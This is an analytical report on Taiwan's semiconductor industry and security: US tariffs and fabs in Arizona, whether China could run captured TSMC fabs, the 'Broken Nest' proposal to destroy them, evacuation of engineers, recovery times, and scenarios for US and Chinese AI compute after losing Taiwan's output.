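The incentive also depends on the chip tariffs, which Washington was still preparing in September. Taipei wanted the quotas settled first, and Cheng said of the tariffs, "the later the better", in CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In late November, after Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, Taiwan said it was confident of keeping its 15% rate, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

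### Do fabs in America weaken the shield?

Critics in Taiwan think the chip industry does protect it. Hsu Yu-chen, an opposition legislator, said in 2025 that splitting TSMC's most advanced capacity would take away the island's strategic leverage. When TSMC pledged another $100 billion to the United States in July 2026, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

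That policy may preserve less of Taiwan's leverage over AI than it seems to. Nvidia's newest accelerators use TSMC's 3 nm process, although TSMC already sells 2 nm chips. Accelerator designers often wait for a process to mature because early defects ruin many large dies. TSMC is due to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027, so even if Taiwan keeps the newest process, Arizona could make chips like Nvidia's best, though far fewer of them.

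New American fabs could affect Washington's willingness to fight for Taiwan in two opposite ways. The United States would lose less if Taiwan fell, so it would have less reason to defend the island. But China would find it harder to blackmail Washington by threatening the chip supply, which might leave an American president freer to act. Hsu's argument relies on the first effect and Lutnick's on the second, and there is no good evidence about which is larger.

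Neither effect is likely to be big this decade. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

In the 2000s, Taiwanese companies moved most of their notebook assembly to mainland China, which took away much of the shield Addison had described. China did not attack, and the United States kept selling Taiwan weapons. This is only weak evidence that moving fabs is safe, because Taiwan's growing lead in chips may have made up for the loss.

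The way Washington made its demands may have done more damage than the fabs will. The Stimson Center says the pressure has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. That makes the United States less useful to them as an ally, however many chips it needs.

### Does AI make Taiwan safer or more of a target?

Hsiao points out that AI has raised Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing, because China wanted the island long before anyone was training large models. This should give the United States more reason to defend Taiwan. The Stimson Center argues, optimistically, that joint investment in AI will tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's.

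But AI weakens the Chinese half. Export controls keep most of TSMC's accelerators from China, so Beijing has little to lose if TSMC stops making them, while its main rival depends on them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe how that could become a motive for war:

1. China's leaders conclude that AI will bring a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. They see the United States pulling ahead because it has more chips, and doubt that China can catch up.
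3. They notice that nearly all those chips come from Taiwan, but that new American fabs will gradually change this.
4. They decide to act before the opportunity passes.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict this. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decisions, and they note that Beijing may think talk of superhuman AI is overblown. China's economic troubles and corruption in its armed forces are further reasons to wait. Chinese AI models are also only months behind American ones, which makes the second step less likely.

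The argument also has a timing problem. Leaders who feared an American breakthrough within a year or two would gain little by cutting off new chips, because the accelerators already installed would keep the United States well ahead for that long. An attack on the fabs makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest, but such a government also has more time to build its own fabs and less need to risk an attack.

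The absence of a war since 2000 doesn't show that the shield works, because the American navy and the difficulty of landing an army on Taiwan could also explain it. Beijing's reactions to events are more informative. Bloomberg Economics has an index of tension in the Taiwan Strait, based on Chinese military activity and official statements. It peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taipei, and rose again after President Lai Ching-te took office in 2024. The first broad chip controls came in October 2022, after the peak. So far, Chinese pressure seems to follow Taiwanese and American politics more than access to chips, though an index of daily pressure may be of little use in predicting a decision to invade.

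AI would appear to be making Taiwan a target if Chinese leaders or military writers began to describe the fabs as a source of American power that China has to remove, if Chinese forces practiced stopping chip exports in particular, or if China stockpiled foreign chips and chip-making materials well beyond what export controls would explain. If American arms sales and official commitments to Taiwan shrank as Arizona's chip output grew, that would suggest the chips had mattered to Washington all along.

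If Congress passes the MATCH Act this month, it will sharply tighten the controls on China's chip industry without any change in Taiwan's own politics. A lasting rise in military pressure on Taiwan afterward, with no other obvious cause, would suggest that Beijing now links the island to the contest over chips.

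## Could an invader run captured fabs, and would threatening to destroy them deter one?

If China took Taiwan with TSMC's fabs undamaged, it would own the world's best chip-making machines. The companies that supply and repair those machines are mostly in Europe, Japan and the United States, and without their support the most advanced lines would probably break down within months. Some American strategists don't want to rely on that, and would either destroy the fabs to keep them from China or threaten to destroy them to try to deter an attack.

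### What a fab needs to keep running

A fab runs day and night. The times below are rough estimates for a leading-edge fab that survives the fighting and then loses one of the things it depends on:

| What the fab loses | Output starts to fall | How a captor might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Steady power | At once | Generators, then fuel from the mainland |
| Its own staff | Within days | Pay, coercion or engineers from SMIC |
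| Foreign service engineers | 1–4 weeks | TSMC's own maintenance crews |
| Spare parts | 2–8 weeks for EUV machines, longer for others | Parts from idle machines |
| Chemicals, gases and wafers | 1–4 months | Chinese suppliers and smuggling |
| Software licenses and updates | Several months | Old versions |
| Customers' new designs | A year or more | Existing photomasks, then Chinese designs |

TSMC doesn't publish its stocks of parts and chemicals, so most of these times are assumptions. The order is more reliable than the numbers.

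A fab can take weeks to recover from even a short power cut. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and did not return to normal until about the end of March, even though all its suppliers were willing to help.

Replacing the staff would be harder than restoring the power. TSMC employs about 73,000 people, according to Yadav and Reason's report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, which compares ways of keeping the fabs from China. The Baker Institute (2024), a think tank in Texas, argues that even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate production, because TSMC's results depend on unusual precision and effort.

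The captor could replace some of the foreign service engineers with TSMC staff, who already do some routine maintenance on EUV machines. Spare parts are a bigger problem. People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg that the equipment quickly stops working without spares from ASML (Taipei Times, 2024).

One part that wears out is the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. It loses 10% of its performance in about 46 days, according to an ASML talk summarized in Fred Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. At that rate, a machine would have half its light after ten months and would print much more slowly. ASML says swapping the collector takes less than eight hours on newer models, but the replacement has to come from ASML.

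Suppliers walked out on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, in 2018. The United States banned exports to it from October 30, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018). Applied Materials' staff left that day and ASML's left within days, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Jinhua kept making chips, but Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that it would stop by March 2019, four to five months after the ban, because its imported materials were running out.

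Jinhua was much weaker than TSMC, with only a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers a month. It also lost more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers its Taiwanese partner UMC had sent. TSMC's staff know far more about fixing their machines than Jinhua's did, though their processes tolerate far less error.

If all the foreign suppliers left TSMC at once, its leading-edge output might fall by half within three months and nearly stop within a year. Some chips would keep coming out at first, because wafers spend months in the fab and those past their last EUV step need only older kinds of machines. Lines for older nodes would run longest, because SMIC's engineers know that equipment and Chinese companies make more of the parts and chemicals it needs.

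### What China could keep from dead fabs

For AI, the most valuable thing in Taiwan might be unfinished accelerators. Nvidia has about eight weeks' production in packaging, assembly and testing at any time, which comes to 3.5 million H100e at this year's rate. China could finish them only if the packaging plants survived and kept working for another two months. It would also probably capture only part of this stock, because some of the work takes place outside Taiwan and customers would rush to ship what they could if they saw an attack coming. But even a quarter of the total would match what Huawei should make this year.

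Captured EUV machines would be useful too. ASML had shipped more than 200 of them by May 2024, and TSMC had bought more than anyone else. Suppose China captured 100, kept 20 running and stripped the other 80 for parts. According to Chen's summary, about 97 machines made 11 million exposures in the second quarter of 2021, or about 38,000 per machine per month. Assuming each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, 20 machines could handle 38,000 wafers a month until the parts ran out. Huawei needs only about 3,600 wafers a month from SMIC for this year's Ascend 950s.

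A fab that had lost four fifths of its EUV machines could therefore still make more AI processors than China could supply with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korean and American companies would presumably stop selling HBM to China, leaving it with only its own. By 2028 Nvidia may get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does. If captured fabs let Huawei match that efficiency, its output using only Chinese HBM would rise from about 1 million H100e to 9 million in 2028. The 9 million is an upper limit because Huawei would have to redesign its chips for TSMC's process, which takes a year or longer, and the fabs would have to keep working in the meantime.

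China could also study the equipment, process records and test data, and question the engineers. The Baker Institute compares this with Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 leading German rocket personnel to the United States after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that they had advanced its rocket programs by ten years.

Saving ten years in chip-making would move AI Futures Project's forecast for commercial Chinese EUV from 2037–2044 to 2027–2034. But the people who know how to build EUV machines work for ASML and its suppliers, while TSMC's engineers know how to use them. Taiwan's engineers could help more with improving SMIC's yields and fixing faults in its processes. Liang Mong Song's move to SMIC suggests that a small group of willing engineers can save years on such work. The Germans in Paperclip worked for a country that could supply everything they needed,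 and China under an embargo could not do that for TSMC's engineers.

### If TSMC changed hands without an invasion

An invasion may be the worst way to get working fabs. The Baker Institute describes an alternative called the "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms factories that Nazi Germany took over just before the Second World War. In this scenario, China blocks ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan and offers to stop if state-controlled Chinese companies get control of TSMC. Taiwan gives in but stays nominally independent, with its fabs unbombed and its engineers still at work.

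Foreign suppliers might stay as well. Cutting off supplies to TSMC would also deprive the countries that buy its chips, which the Baker Institute calls an "economic murder-suicide pact". China could offer to keep selling chips to any country whose companies kept servicing the fabs, and governments might find that hard to refuse.

This requires Taiwan to surrender its most important company while it still has an army, and the United States to allow it. Taiwan could make this harder in advance by taking a "golden share" in TSMC that would let the government veto any buyer. TSMC could also give employees shares that would become worthless if a Chinese entity took control. Still, China would gain the most in this case, and a plan that depends on suppliers leaving would protect least against it.

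### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known plan for destroying the fabs appears in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. The title refers to a Chinese proverb, "Beneath a broken nest, how could any eggs be whole?" McKinney later wrote that one inspiration was a Chinese science fiction novel in which Earth deters invaders by threatening an act that would destroy both worlds.

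McKinney and Harris distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an enemy that its attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even a successful attack would leave it worse off. They doubt that denial can still protect Taiwan, because China's military could probably overrun the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to succeed in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. This is one person's account of a goal, so it is weak evidence that China could meet it. They also think an American threat to fight a nuclear power is hard to believe, and that restoring the old military balance would mean an arms race.

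So McKinney and Harris want China to expect a punishment that doesn't depend on American forces. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and they expect the loss of TSMC to paralyze its high-tech industries in the middle of a war and hurt its economy for years afterward. To make the threat believable, they suggest an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed.

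They don't expect this to be enough on its own. Their other proposals include:

- weapons suited to defending the island, such as mobile missile launchers and sea mines, and preparations for guerrilla war;
- plans to evacuate skilled chip workers and give them refuge abroad;
- Taiwanese missiles aimed at chip fabs in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai;
- sanctions prepared in advance, especially on chips;
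- a warning that the United States might let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons.

The United States would also reassure China that it did not support Taiwanese independence, to make continued peace easier for Beijing to accept.

### Would China believe the threat, and would it care?

A small example shows what the threat has to achieve. Its numbers are illustrative and measure how much better or worse off each side would consider itself than if peace continued.

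| Outcome | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't attack | 0 | 0 |
| China conquers Taiwan and the fabs survive | +5 | −80 |
| China conquers Taiwan and Taiwan destroys the fabs | −5 | −90 |

If China is sure that Taiwan would destroy the fabs, it expects to lose 5 points by attacking, so it doesn't attack. But once an invasion has begun, Taiwan is better off leaving the fabs intact, which gives it −80 rather than −90. Chinese leaders can see this beforehand, so they have reason to think Taiwan is bluffing. In this example, the threat deters them only if they believe there is more than a 50% chance that Taiwan would carry it out.

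An automatic trigger would solve this by taking the decision away from Taiwan, but it would create other problems. A 1% chance each year of a false alarm setting it off would add up to nearly 10% over ten years. It might also destroy the fabs in a war that Taiwan would have won. Someone would also have to define what counts as an invasion. Yadav and Reason describe a plan in which China first takes Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the mainland, then the Penghu Islands, and only then lands on Taiwan's main island. If the trigger ignored the first two steps, it might go off too late, but counting them as an invasion would mean sacrificing Taiwan's main industry over a few small islands. The trigger also wouldn't respond to a coerced sale of TSMC.

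The threat also matters only to a government that is close to indifferent about attacking. In the table, the fabs are worth 10 points to China, the difference between +5 and −5. If China valued unification 20 points more, it would gain 25 points by attacking if the fabs survived and 15 if they were destroyed, so it would attack either way. If it expected the war to do 20 points more harm, it would stay out either way.

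Most critics think the fabs would matter too little to China's decision to deter an invasion. Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who wrote a reply to the article, argued that losing them would add little to the economic damage of any war across the strait. Cliff (2022) agrees in *Broken Nest*, a podcast from the Army War College, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. TSMC's foundry revenue is about $160 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate, although losing the chips would also halt production of goods worth far more. Cliff adds that formal unification would be almost entirely symbolic for Beijing, so outsiders cannot calculate how much loss it would accept to achieve it.

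McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that the fabs don't have to be China's main motive to affect its decision. Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC, so at least some influential people there see capturing it as a benefit of invading. McKinney accepts that the deterrent effect would be marginal and hard to measure. That claim is reasonable, but justifying the destruction of Taiwan's most important industry would require a much stronger one.

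He also points out that export controls weaken the threat by leaving China with less to lose. Chinese leaders might even welcome the fabs' destruction if they thought it would hurt the United States more than China.

McKinney and Harris offer Sweden as a precedent. Sweden threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War, and Germany never did. But Sweden also sold Germany iron ore for most of the war, so Germany had little reason to invade for it. Taiwan could make the same threat, but American rules stop TSMC from selling China its best AI chips, so China can't buy them from TSMC the way Germany bought Swedish ore.

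### Who would carry it out?

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to decide whether to destroy the fabs, but some of the best-known supporters of destroying them want the United States to decide. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) quotes Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, as saying that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. He had earlier compared the power China would gain to OPEC's power over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*.

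Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, took the same position before his appointment. According to Data Center Dynamics, he called destroying or disabling TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan, and said this was "not just a Taiwanese decision".

O'Brien and Colby mainly want to keep the fabs out of China's hands if deterrence fails, and that argument works even if the threat deters no one. The threat is also more believable from the United States than from Taiwan, since Americans would not have to live on the island afterward. But McKinney and Harris's plan depends on the United States doing nothing that China would see as an act of war. An American strike on Taiwanese soil, which China considers its own, would very likely count as one. Having the United States destroy the fabs therefore gives up the original plan's main attraction, a way to punish China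 without a war between nuclear powers.

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea of threatening to destroy its fabs. After Congressman Seth Moulton said in May 2023 that the United States should tell China it would destroy TSMC if China invaded, Taiwan's defense minister replied that the island would not tolerate it, TechSpot reported. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also objects that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its own missiles during the war.

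China has already used talk of demolition in disinformation. SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) describes a Chinese campaign that built lies and half-truths around the article. Its main message, McKinney writes, was that the United States planned to blow up TSMC, usually without mentioning that this would follow a Chinese invasion. Taiwanese people who believe this may be less willing to fight alongside the United States.

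TSMC's engineers might disable the machines themselves, whatever their government decides. Yadav and Reason point out that the engineers have the access and knowledge to do this. That makes it harder for China to count on getting working fabs, even if it thinks Taipei is bluffing about destroying them.

### Keeping the fabs from China without demolishing them

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* mainly argues that there may be no need to destroy captured fabs, because they would soon stop anyway. The United States could forbid Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to support the fabs, which could then neither maintain their equipment nor keep up with competitors. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, similarly said that China might capture the golden hen but would get no golden eggs. ASML and TSMC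 can also disable the most advanced machines remotely, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in 2024.

McKinney thinks that relying on suppliers comes close to inviting China to take TSMC. He expects Chinese engineers to find workable substitutes eventually, as they have for some uses of DUV machines. Yadav and Reason raise a more immediate problem. Governments would probably impose sanctions after an invasion, but they doubt that so many countries would keep them up against an economy as large as China's. They compare this with the alternatives:

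| Option | Yadav and Reason's view | If Taiwan survives the war |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the fabs | Weak as a threat and hard to carry out | Taiwan has to rebuild them |
| Sabotage key machines | More credible, but a last resort | Repairs may be quicker than new fabs |
| Evacuate key staff | Unlikely because of the logistics | The staff may not come back |
| Rely on sanctions | Likely to start, unlikely to last | Suppliers can return |

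The embargo on EUV machines has held for seven years, which gives some reason for optimism about the last option. But those years were peaceful, and the ban did most countries very little harm. After a war, the same governments would be desperately short of chips, and China might offer to sell them some if they supplied spare parts.

An embargo still has one large advantage over demolition, which is that it can wait until the war's outcome is clear, and suppliers can go back to work if Taiwan wins. If Taiwan loses, a year without parts and chemicals would do much of the damage to the advanced lines that explosives would have done. The embargo would not stop China from using the unfinished accelerators or stripping some machines for parts to keep a few others running. Someone whose main worry is Chinese AI should probably prioritize getting finished chips and HBM off the island early and keeping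 foreign HBM away from China afterward.

Evacuating people would also leave the fabs intact. Nobody could move all 73,000 employees and their families, but a small share of the employees may have skills that SMIC's staff could not replace. If that share were 2%, it would be about 1,500 people, nearly as many as in Operation Paperclip. With their families they might number 6,000, and twenty large airliners could carry them.

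Timing an evacuation of engineers would be harder than transporting them. Moving them before an attack would reduce Taiwan's output and might start a panic, but China could close the airports within hours of the first missile. Yadav and Reason think evacuation could work only if Taiwan held out for a long time. The government would also need to know whom to move, and those people would have to agree to go.

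American troops did something similar in 1945. Before handing the German city of Jena over to the Soviets, they took dozens of scientists and managers from the optics company Zeiss west. The Soviets later dismantled much of the factory. The evacuees started again in Oberkochen, where a Zeiss subsidiary now makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. But the people who stayed in Jena also rebuilt their company, and it remained an important optics maker throughout the Cold War. Evacuating Taiwan's engineers might likewise help new fabs in Arizona or Japan more than it would hurt China.

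## Who would come out ahead if Taiwan's fabs were lost?

China could stop Taiwan's chip output without damaging any fabs by blockading the island and keeping fuel tankers out. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, natural gas generates over 40% of its electricity, and its tanks hold only about eleven days' supply of gas. It faced a milder version of this problem in 2026, when the Gulf war cut off gas from Qatar but tankers could still reach Taiwan. In April, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more in other regions.

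The government could ration power and supply the fabs first, since TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. That might keep them running for some weeks, but imported chemicals would run short and finished chips could not reach customers.

Taiwan's fabs would still be there after a blockade. If a six-month blockade stopped production for nine months, including the time to restart, customers would lose about nine months of growth, which would then resume. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, estimates that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, about half of Bloomberg Economics' estimate, and Taiwan's output by nearly 40%, about three times Bloomberg's estimate. Neither set of estimates deserves much confidence, because nobody knows how tight a blockade would be or how long it would last.

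Missiles, ground fighting or sabotage could do more lasting harm, by destroying machines that take years to replace. So could a large enough earthquake.

### How fast fabs have recovered before

| Event | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in central Taiwan, 1999 | Fabs in Hsinchu lost power for days and many wafers broke | Mostly normal within a few weeks |
| Computer virus at TSMC, 2018 | Machines stopped in several fabs | About three days |
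| Fire at Renesas in Japan, 2021 | 23 machines in one cleanroom | About 100 days |
| Earthquake off eastern Taiwan, 2024 | Machines stopped and some wafers were ruined | 70% of machines within 10 hours, all within three days |

These recoveries are an encouraging sign of how fabs would cope with accidents, but a poor guide to how they would fare in a war. The 1999 earthquake was centered about 110 km from Hsinchu, and the 2024 earthquake was on the far side of Taiwan's central mountains. Neither did serious structural damage to the leading fabs.

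The Renesas fire is the closest of the four to an attack, because it destroyed equipment. It burned only about 600 square meters, and toolmakers rushed to help because carmakers were desperate for the chips. Replacing 23 machines and getting back to full output still took more than three months. A large fab has more than a thousand machines, and after a war every damaged fab would need replacements from the same few suppliers.

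### What TSMC has in Arizona

On December 4, 2026, President Trump and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the fifth phase of the company's campus in Phoenix. Wei announced an additional $100 billion, which Trump said brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then said the money was part of the $265 billion it had already announced, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but the White House stuck to the $365 billion figure.

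| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in, output due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16, a more advanced version | Under construction |
| Fab 4 | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction |
| Fab 5 | More advanced still | Groundbreaking on December 4 |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |
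| The other six plants | 2 nm or newer for the fabs, plus packaging | Planned |

The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in the full plan. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the same total of 12 plants but doesn't break it down. The split could still change. A US official told Bloomberg that one of the four plants added in July might do packaging instead, depending on the market (TrendForce, 2026).

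The 12 plants cost $265 billion in total, or about $22 billion each on average, which fits the figure of more than $20 billion per fab that Brown cites from Bloomberg. Bloomberg's source expected the four newest plants to open in the 2030s. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the timing would depend on customers.

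TSMC's record so far gives some reason to be cautious about the dates. In December 2022, TSMC had already started building its second Arizona fab and expected to produce chips there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed production to 2028, then moved it up to late 2027 because American customers pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October TSMC moved the date up slightly again, 张 reported. If the fab opens on time, it will have taken nearly five years. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which makes older kinds of chips, took about 32 months from the start of construction to production.

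### How many accelerators Arizona could make

TSMC doesn't publish the output of its first Arizona fab, but Apple has given a clue. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, quotes Tim Cook, Apple's executive chair, as saying that the fab's count of Apple chips would pass 100 million by the end of the year. Assuming 550 working phone processors per wafer, and the 29 working accelerator dies per wafer calculated earlier for a good 4 nm line:

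*100 million ÷ 550 ≈ 180,000 wafers*

*180,000 × 29 dies ÷ 2 dies per accelerator ≈ 2.6 million accelerators*

A Blackwell accelerator is about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so those wafers could have provided 6.5 million H100e. The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC expected Arizona's output to grow 1.8-fold this year. If Cook was counting chips from both 2025 and 2026, the total for 2026 alone would therefore be nearer 4 million H100e.

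Even 4 million H100e is more than four times Huawei's likely output for 2026. The real potential may be higher, because this estimate leaves out wafers the fab makes for other customers. But Apple would have to give up its wafers, which would hurt phone production. In a war, the American government could force Apple to do so.

### Samsung, Intel and Japan

Samsung has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla has ordered its AI6 chips. Intel makes its most advanced processors in Arizona. Both could produce accelerators for customers that had already designed chips for their processes, but Nvidia designs its chips for TSMC's. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that switching to a new foundry takes about five years. His estimate may be high, because he has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving and because customers that had lost their supplier would accept risks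 they refuse today, but few could switch in less than two years.

In Japan, TSMC's 3 nm fab should add capacity from 2028, and Rapidus may add a little more.

Taiwan had 71% of the world's advanced capacity in 2021 and should have 58% in 2030, according to a TrendForce forecast in New Electronics' *US set to account for 20 per cent of advanced semiconductor capacity*. TrendForce (2025) expected the United States to have 22% by then. SemiMedia reports another TrendForce forecast of about 55% for Taiwan. The July expansion should have little effect on these numbers, because most of its fabs will open after 2030. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

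Losing Taiwan in 2030 would still remove more than half of the world's advanced capacity. Arizona's capacity is growing more slowly than headlines suggest. TrendForce reported that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the company finished its earlier plan for six fabs, but construction under that plan was already due to continue past 2030.

### The packaging gap

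Accelerator dies made in the United States still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. TSMC confirmed in April that it had started work on its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The American company Amkor is building another nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Intel already offers a packaging method that competes with TSMC's CoWoS. When an analyst asked in July, Wei welcomed the competition because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

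Most new packaging capacity is still going to Taiwan, where TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging bases around the southern city of Taibao (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Until the packaging plants in Arizona open, a war could leave the United States with working fabs but few ways to package their chips.

### Twenty months or fifteen years?

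*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites two estimates of how long the world would take to recover. In one, rivals take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world processor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from how each defines recovery. Rivals could match TSMC's technology quickly, and judged by launch date, Samsung and Intel have already done so at 2 nm. Making as many chips as Taiwan does would take far longer.

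The estimates also differ on whether TSMC's engineers would survive. The best of them work in Taiwan and fly out when an overseas fab has a problem its own staff can't solve. If they escaped or were free to work after the war, new fabs could reach good yields in a year or two. Without them, other companies would have to rediscover many of the faults TSMC has already found.

The 15-year estimate is probably too pessimistic about volume. By Bloomberg Economics' figures, losing Taiwan would leave the world with 38% of its cutting-edge logic capacity and 69% of the rest, far more than existed in the early 2000s. Some foreign fabs would also lose output because they depend on Taiwanese parts and materials, but they would not all stop for 15 years.

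Twenty months is too optimistic if it means replacing the lost chips, because even an ordinary fab takes longer than that to build and ramp up. The supply of EUV machines would also slow the replacement. If TSMC has 150 in Taiwan and ASML delivers about 50 a year, replacing them would take three years of ASML's entire output, leaving none for Samsung, Intel or the memory makers. ASML is expanding, but not fast enough to avoid the problem.

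Money would be less of an obstacle. TSMC has spent roughly $230 billion worldwide on buildings and equipment since 2021. The big cloud companies spend more than that in a year, and governments would surely help.

A reasonable guess is that new fabs would take three to five years to replace a useful share of Taiwan's advanced output, and most of a decade to replace all of it. Fabs already under construction when the war began would shorten the first period. Nobody has rebuilt an industry like this after such a loss, so both estimates could easily be wrong by years.

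### Three scenarios

The stock-and-flow formula gives scenarios, rather than forecasts, for how the loss would affect each side's compute. As in the earlier example, the United States starts with 72 units and China with 10, and both retire 10% of their stock a year. One unit is 1% of the world's stock, or roughly 500,000 H100e at the end of 2026.

**Only Taiwan's output is lost.** The United States gets 8 units in the first year, about what Arizona's existing fab could supply if it made only accelerators and someone outside Taiwan packaged them. US output then grows 1.5-fold a year as more fabs open. China makes 1 unit in the first year, close to what Huawei can make today using only Chinese memory, and doubles its output every year.

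**No one can package the American chips either.** The United States gets nothing new. China's output is the same as before.

**Both sides' fabs are hit.** Neither country gets any new chips.

| End of year | Only Taiwan lost: US / China | No packaging: US / China | Both sides hit: US / China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72 / 10 | 72 / 10 | 72 / 10 |
| 1 | 73 / 10 | 65 / 10 | 65 / 9 |
| 2 | 78 / 11 | 58 / 11 | 58 / 8 |
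| 3 | 88 / 14 | 52 / 14 | 52 / 7 |
| 4 | 106 / 21 | 47 / 21 | 47 / 7 |
| 5 | 136 / 34 | 43 / 34 | 43 / 6 |

If the world lost only Taiwan's output, the United States would still have four times as much compute as China after five years. China would not overtake the United States until year ten, and only if its output kept doubling until then.

Without packaging, the American lead almost disappears by year five, and China overtakes in year six. American fabs do the least good in this scenario, but it is also the cheapest to prevent. If packaging plants opened at the start of year three, Arizona's fabs could have been making and storing dies until then, building up a stock worth 20 units. If the new plants could package that stock within a year, the United States would have about 138 units at the end of year five, slightly more than in the first scenario, because stored dies don't wear out.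 The dies would be a little outdated and the country would have lost two years, but it would still be ahead.

When both countries lose their fabs, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China throughout the five years, so the chips each country already has again decide which one is ahead. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests in a footnote that China might disable American fabs with cyberattacks, that the United States would probably retaliate, and that its larger existing stock of chips might then give the United States an advantage.

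In that scenario data centers would become much more tempting targets. An owner can now replace a destroyed data center within a year or two, but the loss would be permanent if nobody were making accelerators. Judging by its size relative to Huawei's Horinger campus, SpaceX's Colossus 2 has over a million H100e, or more than 2 units, in a single place. The country with the larger stock would also have more to lose from such attacks.

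The results depend heavily on China's growth rate. If its output grew 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, it would overtake the United States in year eight of the packaging scenario, not year six. China might well grow that slowly in a war, because it would probably lose South Korean memory, Japanese photoresist and service from ASML at the same time. *Taiwan war timelines* argues that it would be hard to cut off Chinese chip production without bombing the fabs. The paper is right about a naval blockade, but it gives too little weight to the spare parts and chemicals that China still buys abroad.

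The first scenario may also overstate how well the United States would do. An AI server needs power supplies, circuit boards and cooling parts as well as accelerators, and many of the companies that make those other parts are Taiwanese. South Korea would also have to keep shipping HBM through a war zone.

### Ahead of whom, and compared with what?

The United States would lose far more production than China. If its stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year in peacetime, it would have 450 units after two years. In the first scenario it has 78, so it loses 372. If China's stock doubled every year in peacetime, it would grow from 10 units to 40. It has 11 instead, so it loses 29.

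China would mostly lose access to foreign chips. TSMC makes nearly all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent in foreign data centers, and a war would end most of this trade even if some fabs survived. Huawei could not replace the lost supply for years.

China would come out ahead compared with the peacetime trend, but its position would barely change from the day before the war. After two years, the American lead would be about 7 times, down from 7.2 times before the war. In peacetime, it would have grown to more than 11 times.

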